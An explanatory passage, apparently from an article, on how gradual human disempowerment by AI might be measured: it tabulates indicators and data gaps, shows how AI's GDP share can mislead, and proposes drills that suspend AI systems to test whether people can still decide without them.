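| AI's share of GDP | AI companies' revenue; surveys of firms that use AI | An agreed way to divide output between AI and the people using it |
| Major corporate decisions made by AI | Case studies such as MIT's | Any systematic record of who or what made a decision |
| Spending by AI without supervision | Records of automated trading; samples of agents' actions | A public total |
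| AI's role in making law and policy | Government lists of AI systems | Counts of decisions, and of how often officials overrule AI |
| Complexity of legislation | Academic measures of length and cross-references | A way to separate AI's effect from earlier growth |
| AI-made cultural content | Estimates of how much text AI wrote | Evidence of how much it influences people |

Legal complexity is the easiest of these to measure because laws are public, but it is a weak indicator because legislation was growing longer and more complex well before AI could write it. No statistical agency appears to publish the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Companies would first have to agree on whether a decision counts as made by AI when a board follows an AI recommendation but might have reached the same conclusion anyway.

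AI's share of GDP could be a misleading measure of how much work AI does. Suppose a firm replaces an employee who earned $100,000 with an AI system that costs $1,000 a year. If statisticians measure AI's contribution by what firms pay for it, the replacement adds only $1,000. If the price of AI then halves, AI's measured share could fall even as it does more of the work. The loss of the $100,000 salary would show up more clearly in the labor share.

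EconoTimes points out that the 2025 paper does not specify what level of any measure should trigger action. A more basic gap is that none of these measures directly tests whether an organization could take its decisions back. They all track how much AI does or decides, and people might still be able to reverse a great deal of delegation.

Hospitals already rehearse working without their electronic records. Since January 2025, European Union rules have required banks and other financial firms to plan how they would leave suppliers of critical technology, and to test their plans for keeping services running. Regulators could ask similar organizations to suspend an AI system for a day and record which decisions people could still make, how long they took and how many were wrong. If people became slower and less accurate at the same exercise each year, that would be more direct evidence of disempowerment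 than any of the usage figures.
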